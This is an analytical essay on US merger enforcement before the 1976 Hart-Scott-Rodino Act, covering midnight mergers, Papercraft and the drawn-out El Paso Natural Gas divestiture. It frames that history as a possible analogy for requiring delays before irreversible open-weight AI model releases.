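# Mergers Closed Before 1976, the Difficulty of Undoing Them, and the Case for Holding Open-Weight AI Releases

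## How US merger law worked before 1976

Merger control is the law governments use to stop mergers that would harm competition. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait before completing it. Before the Act, companies could complete a merger and leave the government to object afterwards. When the government objected and won, there was often no longer a separate company to restore. In the best-known case, over a purchase by El Paso Natural Gas, the litigation ran from 1957 to 1974.

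The history bears on a general question: when an act is irreversible, should the law make people wait before doing it?

The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, where users reach it over the internet and the developer can change or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, so the earlier experience with mergers may be useful.

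### Section 7 and its loophole

The main American merger statute is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914. It originally barred a company from buying another company's shares if doing so might substantially lessen competition between the two or tend to create a monopoly. It did not cover buying the other company's factories.

That gap matters because a company bought through its shares goes on existing, with its own plants, contracts, staff and name, and a court can later order the buyer to sell the shares to somebody else. A buyer of assets takes the plants and customer lists themselves and can fold them into its own business. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Dean Foods Co* (1966) gives an example from the Chicago milk trade. Dean Foods bought the operating assets of its rival Bowman Dairy, including its dairies, customer lists and name. Bowman kept its cash and securities,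 stopped selling milk and became an investment fund.

Congress forbade companies to merge by buying shares but let them buy assets such as factories, even though an asset purchase was more lasting. A 1949 House Judiciary Committee report, reprinted in Kintner's (1978) *Legislative History of the Federal Antitrust Laws and Related Statutes*, explained that nearly all mergers in 1914 were made by buying shares. Shares were easier to buy than factories, and a holding company (a company that exists to own other companies) could pay for them by issuing more of its own.

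Two Supreme Court rulings then widened the gap. In 1926 the Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could not act against a company that had bought a rival's shares and used them to take over its physical assets before the Commission issued a complaint. In 1934 the Court extended that deadline to the Commission's final order. A company that had bought shares illegally could therefore keep the rival, even after a complaint, by transferring the rival's plants into its own name before the final order. Section 7 did not apply at all to a company that bought the plants directly.

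Members of Congress regularly introduced bills to close the loophole from 1945 through 1948, but none reached a floor vote. The committee argued in its 1949 report that delay was becoming more harmful, since about 2,500 manufacturing and mining companies, with 5.5 percent of all manufacturing assets, had been absorbed by others between 1940 and 1947. The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 extended Section 7 to purchases of assets. It also changed the test from competition between the acquiring and acquired companies to competition "in any line of commerce in any section of the country", wording that the U.S. Supreme Court was still applying in 1973. Some readers of the 1914 Act had thought that it applied only to mergers between direct rivals, and the House committee wanted the new wording to make clear that the law also covered mergers between a company and its supplier or customer, and between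 companies in unrelated trades. The 1914 Act had in fact covered mergers with suppliers and customers from the start, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1957 and later recalled in the Dean Foods case.

### Stopping monopolies before they form

Lawyers call Section 7 an "incipiency" law. The word comes from the 1914 Senate committee report on the Clayton bill, which described the aim as stopping monopolies "in their incipiency and before consummation". Because the statute covers mergers whose effect "may be" to substantially lessen competition, the government has to prove only that this effect is reasonably probable. It does not have to prove that the merger has harmed anyone or that the buyer meant harm.

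The older Sherman Act of 1890 reaches monopolies and conspiracies that already exist. In a 1945 case against the Aluminum Company of America, the court thought that 90 percent of a market was enough for an unlawful monopoly, that 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was certainly not enough. The House committee replied, as Kintner records, that hardly any American industry had a single firm near 90 percent, and that a company could approach that share through a series of purchases, none of them large enough to break the Sherman Act. The 1950 amendment was meant to let the government intervene before a company got that far.

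In 1966, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a merger could be illegal even if the companies' combined market share was small. Von's Grocery and Shopping Bag Food Stores, two Los Angeles supermarket chains, together held 7.5 percent of their market, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Von's Grocery Co*, a summary for law students. The Court ruled their merger illegal because small grocers in the city were steadily disappearing and Congress had meant to halt that sort of trend early.

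A law of this kind relies on forecasts. It is meant to act before the damage, so it is awkward to enforce after a merger. Enforcing it beforehand is also awkward, because the evidence is a prediction that a reasonable judge may not share. In the Von's case, the trial judge had looked at the same market and found no reasonable probability of harm.

### The course of an ordinary case

A merger began with a private contract, and no statute gave the federal antitrust agencies a chance to review it before it closed. Merging companies almost always kept their plans as secret as they could and moved fast, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Summary of Hart-Scott-Rodino Act* (2013). The merger closed when the buyer paid and took ownership, and lawyers call a merger "consummated" from that point.

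The government might learn of a merger only after it closed, from the press or an unhappy competitor. It kept no full list of mergers. The House committee justified the 1950 amendment with a figure of 2,500 companies that had disappeared through mergers, but this was a minimum estimate from a sample drawn mostly from acquisitions that the financial manuals had happened to print.

The government then investigated and sued. If it won, it could ask for divestiture, a sale of what the buyer had illegally acquired, to restore the competition that the merger had removed. The buyer might have to sell the whole acquired company or only some plants or stores.

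Von's shows how long the later steps could take even when the government sued before the merger closed. The Justice Department filed its complaint in March 1960 and asked for a temporary restraining order, which would have blocked the merger until a judge could hear both sides. The district court refused, and the chains combined. The same court later ruled for the companies on the merits. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on May 31, 1966 and directed a divestiture. The two sides then agreed on terms, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment* (1967), entered on January 30, 1967, six years and ten months after the complaint. Antitrust lawyers call any harm that shoppers suffered in those years interim harm, and selling some stores in 1967 would not make up for it. The harm may have been slight, since the combined company had 7.5 percent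 of the market, but the delay would have been the same for a worse merger. When enforcers later asked Congress for advance notice of mergers, interim harm and protracted litigation were among their main complaints, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Cases like this were also rare. The Justice Department brought only sixteen merger cases between 1914 and 1950 and twenty-seven in the following decade, according to *The Antitrust Division as a Regulatory Agency* (Sullivan, 1986). Its busiest year was 1968, when it brought twenty-four. American companies made 6,107 acquisitions in 1969. Most of those were surely harmless, and the case counts exclude those brought by the Federal Trade Commission, but a company planning a merger in the 1960s could reasonably expect not to hear from either agency.

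### What each agency could ask of a court

Two federal agencies enforced Section 7, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Justice Department's Antitrust Division sues in a federal district court, where a judge hears witnesses and decides. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914 alongside the Clayton Act, hears cases itself. It issues a complaint, takes testimony before its own officials, writes a report and can then order a company to divest, subject to review by a federal court of appeals. Until 1959, a company could ignore an FTC order under the Clayton Act without penalty unless a court of appeals had first enforced it.

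The most important tool before closing was the preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a merger from closing until its legality is decided. The Justice Department could ask for one from the beginning. Section 15 of the Clayton Act, as quoted by federal judge Herlands (1969) in *Opinion and Temporary Restraining Order*, let a district judge issue a temporary order "at any time" on whatever terms seemed just. Private parties who feared injury from a merger could also ask for an injunction.

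No statute gave the FTC such power. The agency began asking Congress for it in 1956, and by 1966 members had introduced at least 37 bills to provide it, none of which passed. The Dean Foods case shows the effect. Lawyers for Dean and Bowman met with the FTC's staff on November 2, 1965 to get their view of the planned purchase. On December 3 the staff warned that it would raise serious antitrust questions. On December 14 Dean's lawyer reported that the companies had signed anyway, and a week later the FTC issued a complaint. It then asked a court of appeals to pause the deal. The court did so briefly, but on January 19, 1966 it decided that the FTC had no authority to make the request and lifted its order. Dean and Bowman closed the deal a few hours later.

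Five days after that, Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark barred major changes to Bowman's structure or to the assets that Dean had bought. In June the Court ruled for the FTC by five votes to four. It relied on the All Writs Act, which originated in the Judiciary Act of 1789 and lets federal courts issue the orders they need to protect their jurisdiction. A court of appeals would eventually have to review the FTC's decision on the merger, and if Bowman no longer existed as a dairy by then, that court would have nothing useful to order. The Supreme Court therefore allowed the FTC to seek an injunction when it could show that an effective remedy would be "virtually impossible" after the merger.

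The ruling was narrow. It let the FTC seek injunctions from the courts of appeals, which do not normally hear witnesses, and the majority did not say whether the FTC deserved one against Dean. But ten years before Congress imposed a general waiting period, the Court had accepted that the difficulty of reversing a merger could itself justify delaying one, case by case, if the government could prove that difficulty in advance.

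Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had given the FTC a power that Congress had repeatedly refused it. He also raised a practical objection that, to win an injunction, the FTC would have to argue forcefully and early that the merger was unlawful, and then sit as a supposedly neutral judge of the same merger. This is a fair objection about the FTC, but it doesn't apply to the Justice Department, which never judged its own cases.

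Congress settled the matter on November 16, 1973, in a section of the law that authorized the trans-Alaska oil pipeline. *Public Law 93-153* (1973) let the FTC ask a district court for a preliminary injunction even before it had issued a complaint, as long as it issued one within a deadline set by the judge, which could be no more than twenty days. The judge had to weigh the FTC's likelihood of winning in the end and "the equities", meaning the order's fairness to everyone it affected. The FTC no longer had to prove that a later remedy would be all but impossible. For most of the period before 1976, then, only the Justice Department had a clear right to ask a trial court to stop a merger. The FTC gained that right less than three years before Congress changed the whole system.

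### Why a preliminary injunction was hard to win

The government could ask a court to halt a merger until trial, but it had to persuade the judge that it would probably win that trial. If the judge was unsure, the merger closed.

To prove a Section 7 case, the government had to establish which products competed with one another and over what area, who sold them, how large each seller was, and how the market was changing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown Shoe Co., Inc., v. United States* (1962), a suit to stop two shoe companies from merging, the trial court's findings covered concentration in manufacturing, concentration in retailing and the ties between the two. The government had to get such information, including sales by product and city, from the merging companies and their rivals, which had no reason to hurry. Congress found in the 1973 law that the FTC lacked adequate authority to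 enforce its subpoenas, its formal demands for documents and testimony, and that this had significantly delayed major investigations.

Fortas similarly wrote that, before a merger closed, the FTC would usually be relying on its staff's recommendation after "a quick exposure of the facts" and would face strenuous opposition. He took this as a reason not to let the FTC ask for an injunction, but it could as easily be a reason to give the government more time.

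In the Dean Foods case, the FTC's affidavits stated that the number of companies selling packaged milk in Chicago had fallen from 107 to 57 in eleven years, and that Dean and Bowman together had about 23 percent of sales. But the staff had eleven weeks to examine the deal before it closed only because the two companies had chosen to ask the FTC about it. When companies told nobody, the government had to gather the same evidence in whatever days remained before the closing, if any.

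## Midnight mergers: why companies closed before the government could sue

Before 1976, some companies completed mergers quickly or quietly so that the government had no chance to seek an injunction first. Thomas Kauper, the Assistant Attorney General in charge of antitrust, called these deals "midnight mergers" when he urged Congress to require advance notice of mergers. He said they were "designed to subvert the Department's authority to seek preliminary relief", which mainly meant preliminary injunctions. Baer (1996) quotes this testimony in a speech for the twentieth anniversary of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The speech is heavily documented but sympathetic to the Act, which Baer helped to enforce as director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition.

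Kauper's definition depends on motive, which the House Judiciary Committee explained in its 1976 report on the bill. A company with a legally doubtful merger had good reason to close it quickly and secretly, then drag out the lawsuit. It would keep the acquired company's profits while the case ran, and the committee thought the government would probably win only a partial or "token" divestiture in the end. El Paso was one of the cases the committee had in mind.

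Others used the term more loosely. A notice in the Federal Register (1994) described the Act as meant to eliminate large midnight mergers, and Cary, another senior FTC official, recalled in 1996 that companies had once been free to negotiate and complete mergers in secret. Companies can have innocent reasons for secrecy and speed. News of a purchase may attract rival bidders or unsettle the staff, and a company may want to close by the end of the year for tax reasons. But an innocent reason for closing early did not make a merger any easier for the government to stop.

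Companies seldom leave evidence that they were avoiding the antitrust agencies. Cary described an exception from 1991, when the law already required companies to report large deals and wait before closing them. Sara Lee owned Kiwi, which had 90 percent of shoe polish sales through mass merchandisers, and it wanted to buy the shoe care business of Reckitt & Colman, including the competing Griffin brand. According to Cary, Sara Lee knew that the agencies would object if they heard of the deal, and it made its offer conditional on the deal not being reported. Purchases under $15 million were exempt from reporting. Sara Lee assigned too much of the price to the British part of the business, which brought the American part under the limit, although Sara Lee's own documents valued it well above that. The FTC found out afterwards. Sara Lee agreed in 1994 to sell Griffin and a second brand, and in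 1996 to pay a $3.1 million penalty. Because it settled, no court tested the FTC's account. But if a company would risk hiding a deal when that was illegal, others had presumably kept deals from the agencies before the law required notice.

### No notice and no waiting period

Complaints about midnight mergers often treated two gaps in the law as one. Companies did not have to tell the government about a planned merger, so it might not know that one was coming. They also did not have to wait before closing, so they could complete a merger even if the government already knew about it.

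The government knew about both the Dean Foods and Von's mergers before they closed. In the Dean Foods case, the companies consulted the FTC's staff beforehand, and in the Von's case, the Justice Department sued before the closing. Better detection would not have changed either outcome, because the government lacked a way to keep the companies apart while it made its case.

A preliminary injunction could delay one merger at a time, but Baer recalled that the FTC usually had too little time to gather the evidence it needed for an injunction, since the companies had no reason to postpone the closing. The Justice Department's experience was similar.

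The two gaps call for different laws. A duty of notice requires a company to file some paperwork and perhaps give up some secrecy. A duty to wait can do much more harm, because financing may lapse or the seller may change its mind, and most of the companies that wait will have done nothing wrong. If the main problem was that the government did not hear of mergers in time, notice should be enough. The case for a compulsory wait depends on showing that the government heard of mergers and still could not act.

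### What Papercraft gained by closing first

Papercraft, a maker of gift wrap, bought its competitor CPS Industries in December 1967 for $5 million. The FTC ruled the purchase illegal and ordered Papercraft to sell CPS. An appraisal valued CPS at $14.9 million, but Papercraft turned down offers of up to $25.5 million and asked for $37.5 million. Meanwhile, it kept more than $11 million in profits from CPS. Congress later cited the case as an example of what was wrong with merger enforcement.

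The profits alone were more than twice what Papercraft had paid. If it had sold CPS at the appraised value, it would have made another $9.9 million, for a total gain of about $21 million on its $5 million purchase, before legal costs and penalties. At the best offer it refused, the total would have been about $31.5 million. Papercraft did far better by making an illegal purchase and losing the case than it would have done by leaving the $5 million in the bank, where it would have earned about $3.9 million at 8 percent interest from the end of 1967 to the middle of 1975.

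These sums measure what the buyer stood to gain, not the harm to people who bought wrapping paper. CPS would have earned some of the $11 million under any owner, and its value might have risen anyway. Baer concedes that the profits companies made from such mergers were "some illegitimate and some not". But a company deciding whether to close early would count all of them, because an order to divest took away the acquired business but let the company keep its past profits.

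The asking price is harder to excuse. It was two and a half times the appraised value and seven and a half times what Papercraft had paid, so it was likely to keep buyers away, and Papercraft kept collecting profits while it had no buyer. Papercraft explained the delay by saying it could not find a "suitable buyer", which Baer took to mean a buyer at a price that Papercraft liked. An owner under orders to sell may honestly think an appraisal too low, and the offer of $25.5 million suggests that this one was, but Papercraft then refused that offer too.

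Papercraft kept CPS for years while the government tried to make it sell. The FTC probably filed its complaint in 1969, at least a year after the purchase. Baer gives that date, citing the FTC's published decision, though the House committee gave 1968. In June 1971 the FTC ordered Papercraft to divest CPS within six months. Papercraft appealed, and in 1973 a federal court of appeals upheld most of the order. The FTC issued an amended order that June. Papercraft still did not sell, and in August 1974 the government sued it for civil penalties. In May 1975, when Papercraft had owned CPS for almost seven and a half years, a district court imposed penalties and gave it sixty days to submit a plan for the sale. Papercraft appealed again, and in 1976 another court of appeals reversed the ruling on how to calculate the penalty.

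The penalty did little to change the incentive, because it punished Papercraft for disobeying the order, not for buying CPS. The order had come three and a half years after the purchase. A company could buy a rival illegally, fight the case, lose, and still avoid a penalty by selling the rival on time.

Papercraft had little need to hide its purchase, and Baer does not suggest that it did. In 1967 the FTC could still seek injunctions only under the narrow power that the Dean Foods ruling had given it. Companies had the same incentive to close quickly when everybody knew about a merger, provided that nobody could stop it in time.

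Closing first also made sense when the company expected to lose. The government eventually won about 90 percent of its merger cases in this period, according to figures that Baer takes from the Senate committee's report. But Congress found that a case brought after the closing took five to six years on average. If an acquired company earned its new owner $1 million a year, an owner certain to lose after five and a half years would still collect $5.5 million before selling the business. Losing would be expensive only if the owner had to sell in a hurry at a poor price, and Papercraft showed how to avoid that. The agencies also brought so few cases that the buyer had a good chance of never being sued.

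A company had to weigh this against its lawyers' fees, its managers' time and years of uncertainty about what it owned. These drawbacks would have put off some buyers, especially where the expected profit was small, but they would have mattered much less to a company about to remove its main competitor.

### How many mergers the government missed

Papercraft is a single case that Congress picked because it was bad. For the general pattern, Baer relied on a 1972 *Antitrust Bulletin* article by Grant Lewis, who counted the government's merger cases from 1956 to 1971. The government challenged 167 mergers and asked for a preliminary injunction in 50 of them, leaving 117, or 70 percent, without a request. Baer inferred that the government had not detected close to 70 percent of the problematic mergers in time to seek an injunction.

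The count does not support that inference. Lewis noted, and Baer repeats in a footnote, that in some cases the government did not ask for an injunction because the companies had voluntarily postponed the merger. The government plainly knew about those mergers, so each one lowers the share that could have gone undetected. Baer does not say how many there were, but if there were twenty, for example, the share could be no higher than 58 percent.

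The government had other possible reasons not to ask for an injunction. It may have known of a merger but lacked the evidence to persuade a judge, a problem Baer describes elsewhere in the speech. It may have expected a refusal like the one in the Von's case, or thought that a particular purchase, perhaps one made through shares, would be easy enough to reverse later. And if the 167 cases include the FTC's as well as the Justice Department's, some came from an agency that could seldom ask for an injunction at all. So 70 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of challenged mergers that the government discovered too late, and the true share could be much lower.

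Lewis's count could also make the old system look better than it was, because it covers only mergers that the government challenged. It omits mergers that nobody noticed and those that the agencies gave up on because the companies had already combined. Baer acknowledges that nobody knows how many there were. Companies made thousands of acquisitions a year by the late 1960s, so even a small proportion would have outnumbered the 167.

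The figures show that the government seldom tried to stop a merger before trial, even when it thought the merger illegal enough to challenge. They cannot show how much of this was due to late discovery and how much to lack of time, so they cannot show whether notice alone would have been enough. Meanwhile, the FTC had begun to try notice alone.

### The FTC's special reports

The idea of advance notice was older than the FTC. The Hepburn bill of 1908 would in effect have required large firms to submit planned mergers to the government, which could have disapproved them. The bill failed, and the antitrust laws of 1914 contained no such requirement. President Eisenhower endorsed advance notice in 1956, and successive FTC chairmen asked Congress for it, according to the FTC's history of the subject.

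While Congress declined to act, the FTC used its existing powers. When it found that a company had broken the law through past mergers, it sometimes ordered the company to get FTC approval before making any more. These orders gave the FTC notice and made the company wait, but they covered only companies the FTC had already found to have broken the law.

The FTC's broader effort to track mergers relied on Section 6 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which let the agency demand "special reports" from companies. In 1967 it began to require reports sixty days before certain mergers in food distribution and cement, and it later added grocery stores and textile mills. In 1969 it extended the program to large mergers in general. Any company under its jurisdiction with at least $250 million in assets or sales had to report when it acquired a company with at least $10 million in either.

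Reports were due sixty days before a merger, but the FTC could not make companies wait that long to close. Section 6 let the agency collect information but gave it no authority to hold up a merger. A company that reported late and closed anyway had broken a reporting rule, but the merger was still valid. According to the FTC's history, no version of the program required companies to delay closing.

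Critics questioned the FTC's power to require such reports, and in 1974 the agency relaxed the requirements. Companies no longer had to report sixty days before closing, but they had to report within ten days of signing an agreement in principle. Most large mergers take longer than ten days to complete, so the agency would usually still have had some warning. But companies that signed and closed within a week could report the merger afterwards without breaking the rule.

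The thresholds also left gaps. They would have covered a giant buying a mid-sized rival, but not a merger of two mid-sized companies that together dominated a small market. CPS, which sold for $5 million, may well have been too small to meet them.

Until late 1973, the reports also went to the FTC, which could not ask a trial court for an injunction. The Justice Department could, but it learned of a reported merger only if the FTC or someone else told it.

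Lewis Engman, the FTC's chairman, told the Senate in 1975 that the agency had no authority to make companies wait before closing a merger. Baer calls this a major problem with the notification program. The FTC learned of mergers in advance, but that did not speed up the companies' answers to its questions. Companies could reply slowly, close on the day they had planned, and face any lawsuit from a stronger position because they already owned the business.

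The minority on the Senate Judiciary Committee opposed the 1976 bill and thought the existing program was enough. This view was reasonable. The largest buyers already had to report their mergers, and the FTC had recently gained the power to ask a district court for an injunction. This combination was less than three years old, and Congress could have waited to see how it worked before imposing a delay on every large merger, most of which were harmless.

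The weakness in that position is that the FTC still had to assemble its evidence before the companies closed, and after 1974 it could not count on any particular number of days to do it. Engman had an interest in asking for more power, but anyone could check the claim about waiting by reading the rules. It is harder to say how much damage the lack of a guaranteed wait did in practice. The best evidence would be a count of reported mergers that the FTC wanted to stop but that closed before it could get to court. Baer's speech, though well documented, does not include that count.

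## The El Paso Natural Gas case, 1957 to 1974

The government sued El Paso over its purchase of Pacific Northwest Pipeline twenty-nine months before the two companies combined their assets, but it took until 1974 to separate them. The purchase was therefore a poor example of the hurried, secret mergers that the House Judiciary Committee complained about in 1976. The case provides little evidence about whether the government needed earlier notice of mergers, but it shows how long a merger could take to undo when the government knew about it and failed to stop it.

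### A competitor that never sold gas in California

In the early 1950s, El Paso Natural Gas was the only company bringing gas into California from other states. It piped the gas to the California border and sold it to local distributors. In 1954 the Federal Power Commission (FPC), which regulated interstate gas pipelines, let a new company, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, build a line from the San Juan Basin, a gas-producing area in New Mexico, to the state of Washington. The 1,500-mile system opened in 1956, according to Williams (2026), the company that runs it today. Pacific Northwest could also import large amounts of Canadian gas, and it had its own reserves in the San Juan Basin and the Rocky Mountains.

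Pacific Northwest wanted to sell some of this gas in California. In 1954 and again in 1955 it tried to supply Canadian gas to Pacific Gas & Electric, the main distributor in the north of the state. In 1956 it negotiated with Southern California Edison, a large industrial user. It never won a contract or built a line into California. But its attempts led to a lower price and other concessions for Edison, according to *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 1968).

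Pacific Northwest had no share of the California market, so market shares alone would have shown no harm from buying it. Pipeline companies compete before they build, because a pipeline costs so much that its owner needs long-term sales contracts first. Rival suppliers therefore compete for the new demand that appears as a region grows. Once a supplier has won that demand and the FPC has approved the contract, nobody else can compete for it. A company trying to enter the market can push prices down even if it fails.

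El Paso had been interested in buying Pacific Northwest since 1954. It made an offer in December 1955, which Pacific Northwest rejected. El Paso reopened talks in the summer of 1956, while Pacific Northwest was still looking for customers in California. That November, El Paso offered to exchange its own shares for Pacific Northwest's. Pacific Northwest's directors accepted, and by May 1957 El Paso held 99.8 percent of the stock.

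The Federal Power Commission found in its *Order Issuing Certificates of Public Convenience and Necessity Authorizing Merger with Conditions* (1959) that El Paso's main purpose in the merger was to get access to gas in Canada and the Rocky Mountains. That may well be true, but legality under Section 7 depends on a merger's likely effect, and El Paso would have removed its potential competitor whatever its purpose.

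### How the merger closed during the lawsuit

The Justice Department sued in federal court in Utah on July 22, 1957, less than three months after the share exchange ended. El Paso then held only shares in Pacific Northwest, and a court could have ordered it to sell them.

On July 16, six days before the suit, the boards of both companies authorized an application to the FPC to merge their assets, and El Paso filed it on August 7. The commissioners later noted that the companies had applied because the Attorney General was about to sue. Section 7 exempted mergers completed under the FPC's authority, so the FPC's approval might have given El Paso a defense.

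For the next two years, the court and the FPC each had a case about the same merger. The Justice Department wrote to the FPC four times in May and June 1958 to ask it to wait for the court. The FPC refused and invited the department to take part in its hearings, but the department declined. The court had set the antitrust trial for November 17, 1958, and El Paso asked the judge to postpone it until the FPC had finished. The FPC told the judge that it would delay its own hearings if he went ahead with the trial, but he postponed the trial on October 13. The FPC approved the merger on December 23, 1959, and the companies completed it on December 31.

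The FPC had no power to decide whether the merger broke the Clayton Act. It weighed competition against other public benefits and decided that those benefits were greater. Pacific Northwest had lost money in 1957 and 1958 after paying its preferred dividends. The FPC expected a combined company to have more sources of gas and raise money more easily, and it thought other pipelines would soon compete in California. California and the FPC's own staff opposed the merger. The staff argued that El Paso could get the same gas supplies by keeping Pacific Northwest as a subsidiary. The commissioners replied that El Paso intended to end that relationship if it could not merge the companies. If El Paso meant this, refusing the merger might have separated the companies fourteen years earlier.

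California appealed, and in 1962 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FPC should have waited for the antitrust court. Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that if a court later found the merger illegal, separating the two companies would waste time and money and raise difficult tax questions. He added that judges might hesitate to condemn a merger if doing so meant undoing it. Both problems already existed by 1962, because the merger was more than two years old and the ruling did not separate the companies.

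Justice John Harlan dissented, and his account of the government's conduct is hard to rebut. The Justice Department did not ask for an injunction when it sued, or when El Paso applied to merge the assets two weeks later. It first asked in September 1958, more than a year after it learned of the plan. The judge refused, and the department never renewed the request or challenged the postponement of the trial. (Harlan relied on El Paso's brief for the fact of the refusal, but no other party denied it.) When California's appeal reached the Supreme Court, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, sided with the FPC and wanted to leave the merger in place until the antitrust case was over.

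El Paso applied openly to a federal agency, waited more than two years for approval, and closed while the government was suing it, so this was not a midnight merger in Kauper's sense. More notice would have added nothing. A wait of a month or two before the December 1959 closing would have added very little, since the government had already had twenty-nine months.

A waiting period before the share exchange might have been more useful, because Pacific Northwest was then still independent. But the government would have had to use the time to get an injunction, and the Utah court refused one in 1958 and later ruled for El Paso after a full trial. The government lacked a reliable way to keep the assets separate until the appeals were over. The judge could have let El Paso keep the shares and ordered it to run Pacific Northwest separately, which would have been much less burdensome than blocking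 the purchase. Even so, the order would have had to restrict El Paso for almost seven years, from July 1957 to the Supreme Court's decision in April 1964, though the company might have done nothing wrong.

### The tax deadline

El Paso had a tax reason to close the merger by December 31, 1959. Pacific Northwest had a $9 million tax loss from 1955 that was about to expire, and no taxable profits to use it against. El Paso had profits, so the combined company could use the loss if the merger took effect in time.

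John Dougherty, who worked on the case for the Justice Department, said in Senate testimony quoted by Baer that closing the merger "in a rush for the sake of a $9 million tax advantage" caused most of the later complexity and delay. Without the merger, he thought, the case could have ended with a sale of Pacific Northwest's stock in 1964. Instead, the two companies' "assets and affairs" became mixed under a single management, even though their pipelines ran through different regions.

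The $9 million tax loss was worth only about $4.7 million, because it reduced taxable income rather than the tax itself, and the federal corporate rate at the time was 52 percent. The FPC also required El Paso to put any tax savings from the merger into a reserve for the benefit of customers. But Pacific Northwest had built up about $53 million of tax losses between 1955 and 1959, so more than the 1955 loss was at stake. The Utah court later found that most of the savings had gone into lower gas rates in the Northwest. The lower rates brought in more business, which helped make the system profitable for El Paso.

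### Why the sale took ten more years

The government added the asset merger to its lawsuit in October 1960. After a trial, the district court ruled for El Paso without a written opinion, adopting word for word the findings that the companies' lawyers had drafted. The Supreme Court reversed on April 6, 1964, in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* It held that Pacific Northwest had been a substantial competitive factor in California as a potential supplier, although it had never sold gas there. The companies had known of the antitrust charge almost from the start, so the Court told the district court to order divestiture "without delay".

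El Paso kept the pipeline for nine years and ten months after that.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1964 to February 1967 | 35 months | The Justice Department settled with El Paso, and the Supreme Court rejected the settlement |
| February 1967 to August 1968 | 18 months | A new judge held hearings and chose a buyer |
| August 1968 to June 1969 | 10 months | The Supreme Court reviewed and rejected the new terms |
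| June 1969 to August 1972 | 38 months | The judge reconsidered the gas reserves, the payment and the buyer |
| August 1972 to January 1974 | 17 months | The Supreme Court affirmed, and the companies carried out the transfer |

The Justice Department was partly responsible for the first three years. It and El Paso agreed on a consent decree (a settlement that a judge enters as a court order) under which El Paso would create a new company and transfer Pacific Northwest's old business to it. California, Edison and Cascade Natural Gas, a distributor in Oregon and Washington that had bought all its gas from Pacific Northwest, thought the new company would be too weak to compete. The judge would not let them join the case.

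They appealed and won. In *Cascade Natural Gas Corp. v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court set the settlement aside, gave the three objectors a right to take part, and sent the case to a different judge. Under the guidelines it suggested, the new company should have at least the same proportion of the gas reserves that Pacific Northwest had when it was independent, and a fair share of the gas found since the merger. It should also be comparably strong financially, and El Paso's interests should not control it.

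### Dividing the gas

The new judge, Hatfield Chilson, opened hearings in October 1967 in Ogden, Utah, because the only federal courtroom in Salt Lake City that could hold all the lawyers was unavailable. Twenty-two outside parties intervened, mostly states, utilities and gas distributors. Nine companies bid for the pipeline. The hearings took 57 days and produced a record of about 15,000 pages.

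The pipeline itself caused little trouble, since everybody knew which pipes had belonged to Pacific Northwest and nobody objected to El Paso's list of physical assets. The gas was much harder to divide because nobody knew how much there was. Engineers had to estimate it from well pressures or from the size and porosity of the rock, and the methods gave different answers. El Paso had already cut its estimates for two of the San Juan formations by 30 to 40 percent. It calculated that Pacific Northwest had held 21.4 percent of the San Juan reserves in 1957, while one bidder's expert argued for 28.6 percent. The experts' estimates of how long the new company could meet its customers' needs ranged from three to twelve years.

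Most of the gas was also already promised to customers. To give the new company enough to compete in California, Chilson would have to take gas from El Paso's existing customers, many of them Californians. He also had to decide what to do with a complicated set of old contracts under which El Paso and Pacific Northwest had bought, exchanged and gathered gas for each other.

In 1968 Chilson awarded the new company 21.8 percent of the San Juan reserves and more than half of the net additions to the two systems' reserves since 1957. He chose Colorado Interstate Gas to run the new company because it was the only bidder with a working pipeline business. The new company would take over about $170 million of El Paso's debt. El Paso would receive five million nonvoting preferred shares in the new company, which it could convert into common stock after five years.

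Chilson admitted that the new company would find it harder to enter California than Pacific Northwest had. El Paso had been the only out-of-state supplier in 1957, but there were three by 1967. El Paso's annual gas revenues had also grown, from $198 million in 1957 to an estimated $370 million in 1968. Chilson expected the new company to have revenues of about $119 million.

### An appeal that almost nobody wanted

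The case then returned to the Supreme Court in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1969), although Utah had asked to withdraw its appeal. California had dropped its own appeal after Colorado Interstate promised in writing to attempt a California project. Its lawyer told the justices that competition would be restored "now perhaps" or probably never, according to the Court's transcript of the argument. States and distributors in the Northwest also wanted the case to end. El Paso's lawyer, Leon Payne, said the company could complete the sale in 90 days.

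The Justice Department had considered appealing but decided against it. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the Court that he had been inclined to appeal, but the department had never flatly opposed Colorado Interstate in the lower court. He had also come to think that Colorado Interstate was the only bidder likely to compete effectively in California. The main opposition came from three individuals, including William Bennett, who had argued California's appeal in 1962.

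The Court refused to let the case drop, and in June 1969 it rejected Chilson's decree. The new company had to have the same competitive position against El Paso in California that Pacific Northwest once had, not just the same percentage of the reserves, and the division of the San Juan reserves did not achieve that. The debt and the preferred shares also left El Paso financially tied to the new company, so the Court demanded a complete break and a cash sale.

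This was a reasonable reading of what the 1964 decision required, but it came at a bad time. Chilson moved the case to Colorado in October 1970 for the convenience of the parties and witnesses, and held more hearings, where two FPC staff members testified that the country was running short of gas. Americans had used more gas in 1968 than they had discovered, and the known reserves supplying the western states would probably run out by 1979. El Paso's remaining southern reserves would cover its existing commitments for only three to five years. Nobody offered evidence against this. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 1971), Chilson found that El Paso itself was no longer competing for new demand in California, because it had no gas to offer.

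The government proposed giving the new company part of El Paso's pipeline to California, some of El Paso's customers there, and enough gas to serve them. It admitted that this would not restore competition until the new company found more gas. Until then, those customers would still get the same gas through the same pipes. Chilson rejected the plan, partly because it would have required El Paso and the new company to jointly run one pipeline network, and the Supreme Court had told him to cut all ties between them.

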